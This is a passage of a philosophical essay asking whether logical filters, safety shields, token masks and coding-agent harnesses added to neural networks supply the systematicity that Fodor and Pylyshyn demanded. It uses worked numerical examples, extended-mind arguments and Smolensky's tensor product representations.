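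### What a veto can add

The simplest filter can only reject the network's answers. Let N be the set of answers the network can give to some input, and R the set the rules allow. The filtered system can give only answers that are in both sets. If "the girl loves John" is not in N, the filtered system cannot give that answer, whatever R contains. This filter therefore cannot give the system an ability that the network lacks, though it can remove one.

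Many networks give every possible output some probability, however small, so in a thin sense they can produce anything, and a filter can make a rare answer common by rejecting the others. If a network printed random digits and a filter accepted them only when they were the correct sum of two input numbers, the system would add perfectly but slowly. The filter would do all the arithmetic, so an explanation of how the system adds could ignore the network.

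The filter on the driving videos cannot work like this, because its rules concern only labels. The rule that a traffic light is never red and green at once applies whatever the camera recorded. The filter excludes impossible combinations of labels, but it doesn't help choose which of the roughly five million possible ones fits the scene. It therefore catches a mistake only when the mistaken labels break a rule.

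A filter can even create a gap in what a system appears able to think. Hadley (1996), in *Connectionism, Systematicity, and Nomic Necessity*, points out that systematicity concerns what someone can think or understand, not what they can believe. A person who believes that Kim sees a tree may be unable to believe that a tree sees Kim. They still understand the second sentence well enough to know that it describes something impossible, and could imagine a cartoon of it. A system whose filter enforces the rule that only animals see can report that Kim sees the tree, but never that the tree sees Kim. Its outputs therefore show the sort of gap that Fodor and Pylyshyn said no mind has. The network behind the filter may have no such gap in what it can think, since blocking a report does not remove the state that led to it.

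Productivity, the capacity to think indefinitely many things with finite means, is the easiest of the four features to settle when the labels are fixed. Forty-one labels have a large but finite number of combinations, and the filter reduces that number.

A token mask built from a grammar with a few rules can permit "this is the dog that chased the cat that ate the rat" and every longer sentence like it. The parser keeps a record of unfinished phrases, and an engineer can give it more memory without changing the rules, which is what Fodor and Pylyshyn expected of a productive machine. The filter is therefore productive, but the model shares only part of that productivity. Where the grammar allows a single token, such as a closing bracket, the mask in effect chooses the token, even if the model gave it little probability. After "the dog that chased the", however, the grammar allows thousands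 of words and the model has to choose. If the model cannot keep track of who chased whom beyond three clauses, the mask will help it produce sentences of any length that are grammatical but make no sense.

### The square and the triangle

Fodor and Pylyshyn thought it absurd to expect animals that are "aRb sighted but bRa blind". One can easily imagine a network like that, which has learnt to recognise a square above a triangle but not a triangle above a square. Its engineers gave it an output for each arrangement. When shown a picture with the triangle on top, it gives "square above triangle" 0.6 and "triangle above square" 0.3.

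The engineers add the rule that exactly one of the two labels is true. If the outputs are independent, the first label alone has a probability of 0.6 × 0.7 = 0.42 and the second alone 0.4 × 0.3 = 0.12. The other two combinations break the rule, so the filter removes them and divides by the remaining 0.54. This gives 0.78 for "square above triangle" and 0.22 for "triangle above square". The answers are now consistent, but the wrong label is still the more probable one, and its probability has risen from 0.6 to 0.78.

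If the network had instead given 0.02 and 0.3, the same rule would have produced the right answer at 0.95. This is the best case for the filter, and it holds even when one output has learnt nothing. Suppose the output for "triangle above square" gives 0.3 for every picture, while the output for "square above triangle" gives 0.9 when the square is on top and 0.02 when it is not. With a cut-off of 0.5 and no filter, the system never reports a triangle above a square. With the filter, it gets both kinds of picture right at 0.95, so it seems to have both abilities although the network has learnt only one.

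| Picture | Raw score, "square above triangle" | Raw score, "triangle above square" | Scores after the rule |
|--|--|--|--|
| Triangle on top | 0.6 | 0.3 | 0.78 and 0.22 |
| Triangle on top | 0.02 | 0.3 | 0.05 and 0.95 |
| Square on top | 0.9 | 0.3 | 0.95 and 0.05 |
| Triangle on top | 0.02 | 0.001 | 0.95 and 0.05 |
| Side by side | 0.02 | 0.1 | 0.16 and 0.84 |

Under an exactly-one rule, the label with the higher raw score always wins, because the odds between the two labels are the odds on the first divided by the odds on the second. For example, scores of 0.6 and 0.3 are odds of 1.5 to 1 and about 0.43 to 1, so the first label is favored by 3.5 to 1, a probability of 0.78. On the picture where the rule succeeded, the network had already scored "triangle above square" higher, at 0.3 against 0.02, so a system that reported the higher score would have been right without the rule. The new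 ability therefore came from the network, which already responded differently to the two pictures and only lacked a working label for one of them. A network that gives "square above triangle" 0.6 when the triangle is on top may be detecting little more than the presence of both shapes, and no rule about the labels can recover the order from that.

The success is also partly luck, because the idle output happened to be 0.3. Any value between 0.02 and 0.9 would have worked, but at 0.001 the rule turns a correct rejection of "square above triangle" into an acceptance with a score of 0.95.

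Engineers can remove this dependence with a repair that works like a small inference from "the square is not above the triangle" to "the triangle is above the square." Clamping would raise the score for "triangle above square" to at least 0.98, even if the raw score were zero. A filter like this adds answers as well as vetoing them.

The filter still does not give the system the thought that the triangle is above the square. Under the exactly-one rule, the label "triangle above square" means "the picture does not show a square above a triangle", which is equivalent only if one shape is always above the other. When the shapes are side by side, the network may correctly give both labels low probabilities, 0.02 for "square above triangle" and 0.1 for "triangle above square", but the rule will then raise the second to 0.84. A system that could represent a triangle, a square and the relation between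 them would not mistake "beside" for "above" merely because the engineers left "beside" off the list of labels.

### Consistency between outputs

Compositionality, the third feature, is why "brown cow" entails "brown", because the word "brown" means the same in both places. A filter can enforce the entailment without the shared meaning. Suppose a network's "brown cow" output responds to brown cows, but its "brown" output, through an accident of the training data, responds to animals lying still. The rule that every brown cow is brown will switch on "brown" whenever "brown cow" is on. The rule links the two outputs by name without affecting what either one detects, so they will never contradict each other even though the "brown" output is mislabeled.

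Filters can most plausibly explain the fourth feature, the systematicity of inference, because they enforce logical rules. Fodor and Pylyshyn say that no mind would conclude that John went shopping when told that he went with one friend or with three, yet fail to conclude it when told that he went with two. A filter can rule out every answer in which John and two friends went shopping but John did not.

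The filter makes the outputs consistent, but consistency is only part of inference. Suppose a network gives "John and Mary went" 0.8 and "John went" 0.4. As with the cat and the animal, a clamping filter can satisfy the rule by raising the conclusion to 0.8 or by lowering the premise to 0.4. Raising the conclusion looks like drawing the inference. Lowering the premise means giving up a belief because one of its consequences looks doubtful, which is sometimes sensible. But in the classical account the step has a direction, because the thought that P and Q tends to cause the thought that P.

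The rules can also have gaps. Four people can form 11 groups of two or more, and an engineer has to write a separate rule of the form "if this group went, this person went" for each member of each group, which makes 28 rules. Forgetting one produces the gap that Fodor and Pylyshyn thought impossible in a mind. They objected to networks because a list of abilities can have any item missing, and the same objection applies to a list of rules.

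Consistency is worth having for its own sake, and it is part of an older ideal of systematicity. Queloz (2025), in *Explainability Through Systematicity*, argues that the debate over Fodor's narrow notion of systematicity has hidden this more demanding one, which he traces to Kant and other eighteenth-century thinkers. On the older notion, a body of thought is systematic if it is consistent, coherent, comprehensive and based on few principles. His examples of failure include a language model whose explanation conflicts with its other outputs. A filter could catch that fault if its rules covered it, but it can do little for most of the rest of the ideal. Two unrelated remarks can be consistent without being coherent, and vetoing answers cannot make a body of answers more comprehensive.

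### Rules with variables

A propositional filter treats each label as an atom, so its rule that exactly one of "square above triangle" and "triangle above square" holds is not about shapes or their positions. If engineers renamed the labels p17 and p18 throughout, the filter would do the same calculations. The words "square", "above" and "triangle" appear in both labels only for the reader, like the label "A&B" on a node.

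A quantified rule uses variables to say, for example, that for any two different things x and y stacked in a picture, either x is above y or y is above x, but not both. To apply this rule, a program needs a representation with a place for x, a place for y and a symbol for the relation between them. If someone replaces "above(square, triangle)" with the single symbol p17, the program can no longer apply the rule.

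Goodale and Mascarenhas give a good example of what variables make possible. From "Ann introduced Bill to Claire", a symbolic system can infer "Someone introduced Bill to Claire" by replacing "Ann" with a variable. The same operation gives "Ann introduced someone to Claire", and it works for any names. It wouldn't work if a single label stood for the whole sentence, because the label would have no part for a variable to replace.

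The practical difference between a propositional filter and a quantified rule grows with the number of objects. Ten shapes give 90 labels of the form "x above y", and a propositional filter needs 45 exactly-one rules to cover them. An eleventh shape adds 20 labels and 10 propositional rules, but the quantified rule stays the same.

But a quantified rule in the specification doesn't guarantee that the running system uses variables. An engineer can write the general rule once and have a program expand it into the 45 propositional rules before the filter runs. The structure of the labels then affects only how the filter is built, as in Ballard's theorem-proving network, whose labels guided the wiring but took no part in the reasoning. Fodor and Pylyshyn's second condition requires the structure of the expressions to affect the processing as it happens.

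Suppose the filter does match variables as it runs, and repairs by elimination. For any two shapes, if the network can tell when one is above the other, the filtered system will also report the reverse. This comes quite close to the mechanism Fodor and Pylyshyn wanted, since it covers arbitrary shapes without anyone having to add the pairs one at a time.

Two things count against treating the rule as a full answer. First, it links each relation only to its own reversal. A network could learn to represent the square above the triangle but not the square above the circle, and the rule would not fill that gap, although a mind that can think about squares, circles and aboveness should be able to combine them. Second, any systematicity the rule supplies comes from an explicit symbolic component that works on structured expressions. This fits Fodor and Pylyshyn's view that classical architecture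 is the only known source of pervasive systematicity. Whether the rule also explains the system's thinking depends on whether the filter is part of the thinker.

In a different hybrid, the network reports only which shapes are present and how high each one is, and a short program outputs that x is above y whenever x is higher. The same ten shape detectors now serve all 90 relations. Because "square above triangle" and "triangle above square" depend on the same detections of squares and triangles, there is a reason the two abilities occur together. A gap could still arise if the network recognised squares only near the top of a picture, but that failure to recognise squares would affect every relation involving them. This hybrid has a much better claim to explain systematicity, but its program is a solver rather than a filter, because the network alone gives no answers about what is above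 what.

### Why reliable behaviour is not an explanation

An engineer could write enough rules to make a filtered system handle every pair in the test set. Fodor and Pylyshyn asked for a mechanism that makes systematicity hold, and they would say that the engineer has only stipulated it.

Brian McLaughlin, a philosopher who worked with Fodor on the argument, later built the demand into the definition of "systematic". As Hadley summarises it, an agent is systematic only if its cognitive architecture *causally ensures* that it can think aRb if and only if it can think bRa. In 1990 Fodor and McLaughlin had put it even more strongly, calling it a law of nature that nobody can think one without being able to think the other, so a theory of mind has to explain why the law holds. They allowed that Smolensky could wire a network to represent aRb just when it represents bRa. But he could as easily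 wire it to represent aRb just when it represents "The Last of the Mohicans", and the architecture would not favour either wiring.

The same is true of a propositional filter. Software that enforces "exactly one of p17 and p18" works the same way whether p18 stands for "triangle above square" or "it is raining in Paris". The pairing is sensible because an engineer chose it, and nothing about how the filter works favours sensible pairings.

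A version of this complaint applies to classical systems too. Smolensky argued that the classical theorist assumes systematicity as part of the definition of a symbol system. Hadley thinks that goes too far, because one can see in outline how a program that operates on constituents would produce it. But he adds that having constituents is not enough. Algorithms must also combine the symbols for John, the girl and loving, and the classical account takes suitable algorithms for granted. Connectionists should then be able to take equally general processing mechanisms for granted. Hadley also doubts that systematicity is as strict a law as Fodor and McLaughlin claim, citing evidence that children show only partial systematicity when they begin to learn language. Queloz likewise notes that classical architectures may be unable to explain systematicity as a matter of law.

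These objections seem right to me as far as they go, but they weaken the demand without removing it.

Hadley allows a network's wiring to be assumed. If a filter may be assumed in the same way, it matters how general the filter is. A filter with one rule for each pair of labels is hardly general, but one that matches variables as it runs is arguably the kind of mechanism Hadley had in mind.

Even perfect behaviour needs an explanation. Goodale and Mascarenhas describe a lookup table that behaves perfectly, with the entries aRa, aRb, bRa and bRb. Adding a filter does not explain why the table has all four entries. A filter that allows exactly those four sentences passes all four from a complete table and three from a table that lacks bRb.

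A filter could explain the completeness only if it acted on whole minds and discarded every mind whose table has a gap. Natural selection might do this, or an engineer might by testing a hundred networks and keeping the systematic ones. That would explain why every surviving mind has all four sentences, but not how any one of them gets from aRb to bRa.

The table and the symbolic system differ when the language grows. Adding a third name, c, brings the number of possible sentences to nine. A system that builds sentences out of names and a relation can form the five new ones after learning one symbol, whereas the table needs five more entries, any of which can be missing.

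Pylyshyn, in *What is Cognitive Science?*, calls a theory weakly equivalent to the person it models if it accounts only for the input-output behaviour, and strongly equivalent if it also gives the procedure that produces the behaviour. His example is arithmetic. Computers do sums in binary, with operations quite unlike the ones taught in school, so a program can match a pupil's answers and still be a poor theory of how the pupil works them out. Similarly, the filtered network that has an accuracy of 0.95 on both kinds of stacked picture could give the same answers as the program that compares heights while working quite differently.

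### Whether anyone can test more than behaviour

A sceptic might reply that we can only test behaviour, because nobody can directly observe the procedure a mind follows. If two theories predict the same answers, there is no fact on which they differ. On this view, a filtered system that passes every test of systematicity is systematic, and it is pointless to ask for an explanation.

Goodale and Mascarenhas answer that systematicity is a property of the system that generates the behaviour, so the challenge was never about imitation. Their account of the challenge is historically accurate, but it will not persuade a sceptic who doubts that anyone can test for such a property.

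Pylyshyn's better reply is that behaviour includes much more than final answers. Researchers can ask people to think aloud as they solve a problem and compare the intermediate steps with those a theory predicts. They can also measure how response times change with the task. In a well-known experiment by Saul Sternberg, people memorised a few letters and then said whether a new letter was among them. Their response times gave evidence of how they searched the list, which their yes-or-no answers alone could not. The times rose steadily with the number of memorised letters, which suggests that people check them one by one. If they stopped at a match, each extra letter should have added about twice as much time when the new letter was absent as when it was present. It added the same amount in both cases, so people seem to check the whole list even after finding the letter.

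The same method works on the square and the triangle. Suppose the filter works by rejection and retry, with raw scores of 0.9 and 0.3 when the square is on top and 0.02 and 0.3 when the triangle is. The final answers are right 95 per cent of the time in both cases. But 66 per cent of draws pass the rule when the square is on top and only 31 per cent when the triangle is, so the system needs an average of about 1.5 attempts in the first case and 3.2 in the second. A system that handled the two orders in the same way would take about as long on both. This timing test would not work on a constraint layer, which does its calculations in a single pass.

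Another of Pylyshyn's examples suggests a test that works for both. He imagines a box that emits electrical pulses, in which one pattern nearly always comes before another, except after a third. The box is sending English words in Morse code, and the regularity is the spelling rule "i before e, except after c". It reveals almost nothing about how the box works, and it would disappear if the box sent German words instead. Pylyshyn's general method is to change the information a system uses without changing how it is built, and see whether the pattern changes.

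An engineer can test whether the filter explains a systematic ability by deleting the exactly-one rule from its specification and leaving the network's weights unchanged. If the system then stops reporting triangles above squares, the ability came from the rule. If it still reports them, the network already had the ability.

Pylyshyn's methods rest on assumptions, for example that a process with more steps takes more time. *Confirmation and the Computational Paradigm* argues that researchers cannot use timings and verbal reports to decide between rival computational models of the mind unless types of computational state correspond to types of brain state. Research on the mind's procedures would then have to proceed alongside research on the brain.

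The sceptic's premise that only final answers can be tested raises a serious difficulty for human minds, but it is false for filtered networks. Engineers can record the network's raw scores before the filter applies its rules, run the network without the filter, and inspect the filter's code to see whether it matches variables or only looks up labels.

The sceptic is right that weak equivalence is enough for someone who only needs correct labels for stacked pictures. They have no reason to care whether the second label comes from recognition or elimination unless they also have to label pictures with the shapes side by side.

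## Deciding whether the filter is part of the thinking system

A filter that matches variables as it runs is a small classical machine, even if the network feeding it is not. There are two ways to read the combined system. On the component reading, the network thinks and the filter checks its outputs, much as a proofreader checks a novelist's pages. On the whole-system reading, the network and the filter think together, so a classical filter makes their thinking at least partly classical.

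Many filters add little classical structure on either reading, because the labels they work on have no parts. A token mask could add more, because its parser keeps a structured description of the text so far, much like the sentence parser that Fodor and Pylyshyn give as an example of a classical process.

### "Neurosymbolic" and "classical" are different claims

Definitions of "neurosymbolic" differ on how closely engineers must join the network to the rules. *A survey of neurosymbolic artificial intelligence*, by Mättas, Järv and Tammet, uses a strict definition. The system must have an explicit symbolic representation with defined operations, such as logical rules or an executable program, and those operations must constrain, check or otherwise take part in the network's training or use. A model that writes a database query for a reasoner to check qualifies, as does an agent behind a shield,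 but a language model that only looks things up with a search tool does not.

Schmid's classification in *Hybridization Beyond Modularity* excludes every system made of interacting but structurally independent parts, because he regards modular construction as a universal design principle for complex AI. It includes systems in which one technique performs the other's function, such as a network that processes rules itself, and systems that translate between learned and symbolic representations. A shield added to a finished agent therefore falls outside Schmid's classification, although Mättas and colleagues count it as neurosymbolic.

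Showing that a system is neurosymbolic doesn't settle whether it is classical, because neither definition refers to constituents. An image classifier with a label filter on its outputs meets the strict condition, although nothing in the system represents the world with structured symbols. A classical system also need not be neurosymbolic. A chess program made entirely of explicit rules is classical but has no neural part, and a network that implemented a classical machine would be classical without a separate symbolic component.

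### Claude Code and the program around the model

The cognitive scientist Gary Marcus, who has argued for neural-symbolic hybrids for more than two decades, makes the best-known recent case for crediting the symbolic part of a system. His example is Claude Code, Anthropic's coding agent, whose source code the company accidentally published at the end of March 2026 (Axios, *Anthropic leaked 500,000 lines of its own source code*, 2026). In *The biggest advance in AI since the LLM*, Marcus points to one file of 3,167 lines, much of it a big IF-THEN conditional with 486 branch points and 12 levels of nesting, inside a deterministic loop. He concludes that Claude Code is neurosymbolic and that this explains why it is good more than scale does. He says the same of any model that calls code, because calling code means "asking symbolic AI to do an important part of the work".

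Marcus is right that Claude Code is much more than a network. *Harness Engineering* (Barbaste, Darrigol and colleagues, 2026), a study of the source code of eleven coding agents, defines an agent as a model plus a harness. The harness is everything except the model, including the tools, permissions, memory and the loop that alternates between the model's output and actions in the world. Anthropic's documentation, as summarised in *What makes a harness a harness* (2026), calls Claude Code the harness and Claude the model inside it. *Externalization in LLM Agents* (2026) also prefers to describe an agent as a model inside a harness rather than as a model with extra capabilities.

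These definitions describe the whole system that acts, which may include parts that don't think. *From Question Answering to Task Completion* (2026) defines an agent as a coupled system of model and harness, but assigns reasoning and planning to the model. The harness presents observations, executes actions, stores the task's state and checks for failures. Someone could accept this definition and still hold that only the model thinks.

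The evidence for Marcus's explanation of the agent's quality is mixed. Barbaste and colleagues describe mini-SWE-agent, a harness of about 100 lines that gives the model only a command line. On SWE-bench Verified, a set of real software problems, it scores in the same range as systems a thousand times larger. The comparison is loose because the models and dates differed, but it doesn't support the idea that a conditional with hundreds of branches makes an agent good. On the other side, they cite an experiment in which a program automatically improved a harness that began with only a command line. Better tools, memory and surrounding code produced the gains, while the system prompt alone did not. Even the smallest harness lets the model run programs, so this evidence fits Marcus's point about calling code better than his point about the conditional.

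Marcus's *Even more good news for the future of neurosymbolic AI* describes a second example, a robotics experiment in which the two components are easier to separate. A network recognises blocks, and a symbolic planner works out how to solve the Tower of Hanoi, a puzzle about moving a stack one piece at a time. With three blocks, the hybrid succeeded 95 per cent of the time, against 34 per cent for the best purely neural robot model. With four blocks, which it had not met in training, the hybrid succeeded 78 per cent of the time, and the two neural models never did. It is hard to deny that the planner does the reasoning about the puzzle. But the planner is a solver, and the hybrid would have no plan without it. A filter that only removed illegal moves would leave the planning to the network.

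### A Tetris button, a notebook and a pencil

In *The Extended Mind*, Clark and Chalmers (1998) argue that components outside the head can be part of a mind. Their example is the computer game Tetris, in which players fit falling shapes into gaps. Rotating a shape in the head takes about 1,000 milliseconds. Pressing a button to rotate it on the screen takes about 300, including the time to choose the button, and players press it partly to find out whether the shape will fit. Clark and Chalmers then imagine a brain implant that rotates shapes as fast as the button does. They argue that if using the implant is thinking, so is using the button, because the two computations have the same structure and differ only in whether they happen inside the skull. According to their parity principle, a process that we would call cognitive if it happened in the head is cognitive wherever it happens.

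The principle applies to a filter for the rule that exactly one of several labels is true. If the network gives each label its own probability by applying a sigmoid to the label's raw score, a constraint layer that renormalises will make each final probability proportional to the label's odds. Most neural classifiers end in a softmax, which makes each probability proportional to the exponential of the label's raw score. That exponential is the odds, so the two calculations are identical. Both turn the square's 0.6 and the triangle's 0.3 into 0.78 and 0.22.

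Engineers treat softmax as part of the network, so to be consistent they should treat this filter the same way. But nobody thinks a network is classical because it ends in a softmax. If the filter is part of the thinking system, it is there as ordinary network arithmetic, so including it doesn't make the system's thinking classical.

Parity arguments have a more general weakness. In *Extended cognition and constitution*, Kirchhoff argues that they either count too much as cognitive or leave unclear how finely to describe what a component does. A filter resembles a careful person if we describe it as ruling out impossible answers, but not if we describe it as dividing by 0.54. Whether it counts as part of the thinking system therefore depends on the level of description, which parity arguments don't specify.

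Besides parity, Clark and Chalmers appeal to a two-way interaction between a person and an outside resource, in which both help to govern behaviour. Their best-known case is Otto, who has Alzheimer's disease and writes addresses in a notebook that he always carries. He can consult it easily and trusts its contents, and he wrote each entry because he accepted it at the time. They argue that the notebook does for Otto what memory does for other people, so he believes that the Museum of Modern Art is on 53rd Street even before he looks it up.

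A filter at the end of a trained network lacks this two-way interaction. Otto consults his notebook and acts on what he reads, but the network receives nothing back from the filter and has no later step in which to use the result. It is more like a writer whose letters pass through a censor. The letters that arrive follow the censor's rules only because of the censor, but the censor is not part of the writer's thinking. If the censor returned the letters with comments and the writer began to write differently, the two would start to interact as Otto and his notebook do.

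Adams and Aizawa argue in *Defending the Bounds of Cognition* that even close interaction with a thinker does not make something part of that thinker. They joke that, on Clark's view, a pencil thinks that 2 + 2 = 4 because it is coupled to a mathematician. Nerves are coupled to the muscles they control without being part of them. Adams and Aizawa call the inference from "connected to a thinker" to "part of the thinker" the coupling-constitution fallacy.

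They propose instead that a cognitive process must involve content that does not come from convention. A stop sign means "stop" because people agreed that it would, but a thought about a tree does not get its meaning from any agreement. The filter's symbol "pedestrian" is like the stop sign, because engineers decided what it would stand for.

This objection could also exclude the network. Engineers named its outputs too, and Adams and Aizawa hold that cognitive processing happens to take place in brains, not in tools outside them. Anyone who uses their criterion to exclude the filter must show that the network passes it. They might argue that the network's detectors respond to pedestrians whatever labels the engineers chose.

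Clark replied in *Coupling, Constitution and the Cognitive Kind* (2006) that these objections do not undermine the extended mind, which Piredda also defends in *The Mark of the Cognitive and the Coupling-Constitution Fallacy* (2017). Adams and Aizawa concede that psychology has no well-established theory of what makes a process cognitive, so neither side can settle the dispute by appealing to one.

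### Rules that a mind follows

People sometimes think by following explicit rules, as when a beginner in physics applies formulas step by step. This is a good reason to consider whether the filter is part of the thinking system. In *On the proper treatment of connectionism*, Smolensky (1988) attributed this kind of thinking to a conscious rule interpreter, and perception, practised movement, fluent speech and expert hunches to an intuitive processor. The two could work together on a mathematical proof, with the intuitive processor suggesting steps and the rule interpreter verifying them. A network with a filter seems to divide the work in the same way. If checking one's own steps is part of thinking, the filter's checks could be too.

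Smolensky saw problems with a hybrid that used separate formalisms for the two jobs. He asked how the two parts would communicate, how the hybrid would change as a beginner became an expert and stopped needing the rules, and how it would explain people's mistakes in applying rules.

His solution was to build the rule interpreter inside the same network. The network would store each rule as a pattern of activity that encoded a sentence. A situation that matched the "if" part of a rule would retrieve the whole pattern, and the network would use its ability to process language to carry out the "then" part. With practice, the weights would come to produce the answer before the slower retrieval finished, so the network would stop using the rule.

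A network cannot retrieve an output filter's rules or apply them to a half-formed answer, and if engineers added the filter after training, practice will never make it less necessary. Smolensky noted in 1988 that most existing networks could not use rules to check their own results. A language model can now read a company's procedures in its prompt and work through them one by one. This is much closer to his rule interpreter than an output filter is, though it is also more fallible.

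In *The Roles of Symbols in Neural-based AI*, Silver and Mitchell also place symbols inside the thinker, but they argue that thinking itself is subsymbolic. In their view, symbols let people explain their thinking and also constrain inference and learning. Someone who reads the word "peach" has one pattern of brain activity for the word and another for the fruit. In their proposed architecture, networks produce both kinds of pattern, and even the step from 7 × 9 to 63 is a mapping between patterns. A filter would fit this account as one such constraint, but if Silver and Mitchell are right, symbols could constrain every conclusion a mind reaches without making that mind classical.

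Fodor and Pylyshyn give a sharper criterion by defining a cognitive architecture as the basic operations, resources and principles "whose domain and range are the representational states of the organism". On this definition, an operation belongs to the architecture if it takes in the organism's representations and produces more of them. They did not apply this criterion to filters, but one can. A driving network's scores represent things on the road, so a label filter takes in representations. If the filter's output goes only to a screen or a braking system, it never becomes a state of the network.

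Defenders of the whole-system reading assume what they need to prove if they reply that the network and filter together are the organism, and that the filter's output is therefore one of its states. If a later step in the system's processing used the filtered output, that would be an independent reason to treat the network and filter as one system.

### Moving the shield into the environment

There is a formal argument that a shield lies outside the agent. Researchers usually model an agent's world as a Markov decision process, which lists the possible states, the actions available in each, the probabilities of what happens next and the rewards. Alshiekh and colleagues note that placing a shield before the agent's choice amounts to changing this model, so that the unsafe actions are missing and each state also records the state of the shield. *Adaptive Shielding via Parametric Safety Proofs*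 (2025) defines a shield as a wrapper around the environment. The paper's safety proof depends on hiding past observations from the agent, which could otherwise cherry-pick among them.

In the water tank example, an agent might try to open the valve at 95 litres, and the shield would keep it shut. If the agent had no shield but the valve jammed shut above 93 litres, it would see the water level change in the same way. Nobody would call a jammed valve part of the agent's thinking, yet the agent may be unable to tell it from a shield.

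The same mathematics can also place the shield inside the agent. *Adaptive Probabilistic Shielding by Learning MDPs for Safe Reinforcement Learning* (2026) combines a policy, the function that picks an action in each state, with a shield that gives a set of permitted actions. The resulting shielded policy keeps the original policy's choice when the shield permits it and otherwise takes the best permitted action. The environment is unchanged. Because both descriptions yield the same behaviour, the formalism cannot show whether the shield belongs to the agent or the environment.

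If redescribing the shield as part of the environment proved that it lies outside the agent, the same reasoning would also put every layer of the network outside the agent. One could move the last layer into the environment, then the layer before it, until nothing was left. Clark and Chalmers mention Herbert Simon's suggestion that a person's own memory is in effect an external resource for the "real" processes of thought, and they suspect that this shrinks the mind too far for most people's tastes. Still, better behaviour alone is no reason to count a shield as part of the agent, because a change in the world could have produced the same improvement.

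An agent's dependence on a shield doesn't show that the shield is part of its thinking, since an agent can come to rely on a wall in the same way. In *Online Shielding for Reinforcement Learning* (2022), most agents that had learned the game Snake with a shield behaved less safely without it than agents that had never had one.

### Three tests for four systems

These arguments suggest three questions that we can answer by examining a system's design. The questions are inferred from a debate about human minds, and the answer to each can be a matter of degree.

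1. Does the filter's result feed the system's later processing? Otto acts on what his notebook tells him, and Fodor and Pylyshyn's definition requires the results of an operation to be states of the system.
2. Does the filter work on representations that the system itself forms and uses? If it reads only the state of the world, it has a weaker claim to be part of the system's thinking.
3. Does the filter act throughout the system's work, or only at a few exits? Clark and Chalmers would be less willing to count a notebook that Otto rarely opened.

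| System | Feeds later processing? | Uses the system's own representations? | Where it acts |
|--|--|--|--|
| Label filter added after training | No | It reads the network's final scores, but the network never uses the result | At one exit |
| Shield that replaces unsafe actions | Only through the world | It reads the state of the environment and the chosen action | At every action, though it seldom changes one |
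| Token mask | Yes, through each chosen token | It works on the model's tokens, but the model never receives the parse | At every token, often with little effect |
| Model that writes code and reads the result | Yes | Yes, the model writes the program and reads its output | Whenever the model runs code |

The label filter is the clearest example of a check outside the thinking system. There is a stronger reason to count a constraint layer with the same rules as part of that system, but only during training, while the layer is shaping the weights.

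An agent with an ordinary shield learns only what happened next in the world. A prompt shield also sends a message that a language-model agent can read and reason about, which makes the shield more like a colleague whose advice enters the agent's thinking. Clark and Chalmers allow that one person's mind could extend into another's, but only with a high degree of trust, reliance and accessibility. But an agent need not trust the shield to choose another action when its first choice is blocked.

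The token mask is the hardest case to judge. When a model fills in an electronic form under a mask, each permitted token feeds the next step, so the mask takes part in writing the form. But the model receives only the tokens, not the structured description the parser used to select them, so the parser's classical processing shapes the text without giving the model any structured representations. The mask seems to be part of the process that writes the form, but only marginally part of the process that decides what the form will say, since it leaves most of the wording open.

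The best candidate for classical cognition is a model that writes and runs code. If someone asks how many days separate two dates, the model writes a short program that subtracts the earlier date from the later, an interpreter runs it, and the answer goes back into the model's input. The program is a structured expression, and the interpreter responds to its structure, since swapping the two dates changes the sign of the answer. The model both writes the program and uses the result. Clark and Chalmers describe long multiplication with pen and paper in much the same terms, though Adams and Aizawa would presumably say that the interpreter, like the pen and paper, is a tool outside the thinking system.

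However, the interpreter is not a filter, because it works out an answer that the model did not have. Automatic tests on code fall between the two. When a coding agent tests its own program, the tests reject bad answers, as a filter does, but the agent then reads the failure report and revises the program. Because of that feedback, the tests are the strongest candidate for being part of the thinking among the systems here that only accept or reject answers.

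### The nearest of the four routes

Fodor and Pylyshyn close their paper with four routes that connectionists could take:

1. They could insist that mental representations have no constituent structure.
2. They could accept structured representations but explain mental processes by association.
3. They could treat networks as the implementation of a classical mind.
4. They could give up the claim that networks are a basis for cognition in general, and keep them for some processes, such as drawing statistical inferences.

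A filtered network is closest to the fourth route. The network estimates from past examples what an image shows, and explicit rules handle the logic. This route concedes a great deal to Fodor and Pylyshyn, who called it "quite a modest estimate" of what networks could do and doubted that much of cognition consists of analysing statistical relations.

Most filters still fit the fourth route poorly. That route requires something other than the network to do the rest of the thinking, and a filter that rejects combinations of labels does very little of it. The labels remain unstructured, so such a system is closer to the first route with a list of rules attached. A model that passes its problems to a program or a planner is a much better example of the fourth route.

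The third route does not describe a filtered network, because the filter runs beside the network and the network does not implement it. Smolensky's built-in rule interpreter would take the third route for conscious rule-following. He refused to extend this account to intuition, and wrote that it would be "a genuine defeat" for his research programme if networks turned out to be mere implementations of symbolic programs.

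A network without a filter might also be on the second or third route, if training had given it structured representations of its own. These could take the form of Smolensky's tensor products, for example, which store constituents and their roles in patterns of activity. Whether a particular network has structured representations depends on its activations and weights, and the filter's rules are not evidence either way.

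## Checking whether the network already has symbolic structure inside

A neural network with a symbolic filter on its outputs is symbolic at the boundary by construction, because engineers write the filter's rules in symbols. It is also natural to describe the network as subsymbolic inside, meaning that it works over features finer than the task's concepts, with no explicit symbols. That is a claim about the network's activations, and it may be false.

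The filter's output can't show whether a network has symbolic structure inside, because networks with different internal structures can produce the same scores. Suppose two networks receive the same picture, and both score "square above triangle" 0.9 and "triangle above square" 0.3. One has a separate detector for each arrangement. The other represents the square, the triangle and their positions, and computes both scores from those. An exactly-one rule added after training turns the scores into 0.95 and 0.05 in both cases.

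To look inside, researchers need an idea of what a symbol would look like in a system whose states are all lists of numbers.

### Two shapes, two positions and four numbers

In 1990 Smolensky, in *Tensor Product Variable Binding and the Representation of Symbolic Structures*, proposed one. A tensor product representation treats a structure as a set of fillers, each paired with a role. In a picture of a square above a triangle, the fillers are the square and the triangle, and the roles are top and bottom. Every filler and every role has its own vector, which is a list of numbers:

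| Item | Vector |
|--|--|
| Square | (2, 1) |
| Triangle | (1, 4) |
| Top | (1, 1) |
| Bottom | (1, −1) |

Binding a filler to a role means multiplying each number in the filler by each number in the role. The square bound to the top gives (2, 2, 1, 1), and the triangle bound to the bottom gives (1, −1, 4, −4). Adding the two gives the representation of the whole picture, (3, 1, 5, −3). If the triangle is on top instead, the same steps give (3, −1, 5, 3).

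Unbinding recovers the parts. To find what is on top in (3, 1, 5, −3), we split it into the pairs (3, 1) and (5, −3). We multiply each pair by the vector for top, number by number, and add the results within each pair, which gives 3 + 1 = 4 and 5 − 3 = 2. The vector for top multiplied by itself in this way gives 2, so we halve both sums to get (2, 1), the square. The same steps with the vector for bottom give 3 − 1 = 2 and 5 + 3 = 8, which halve to (1, 4), the triangle.

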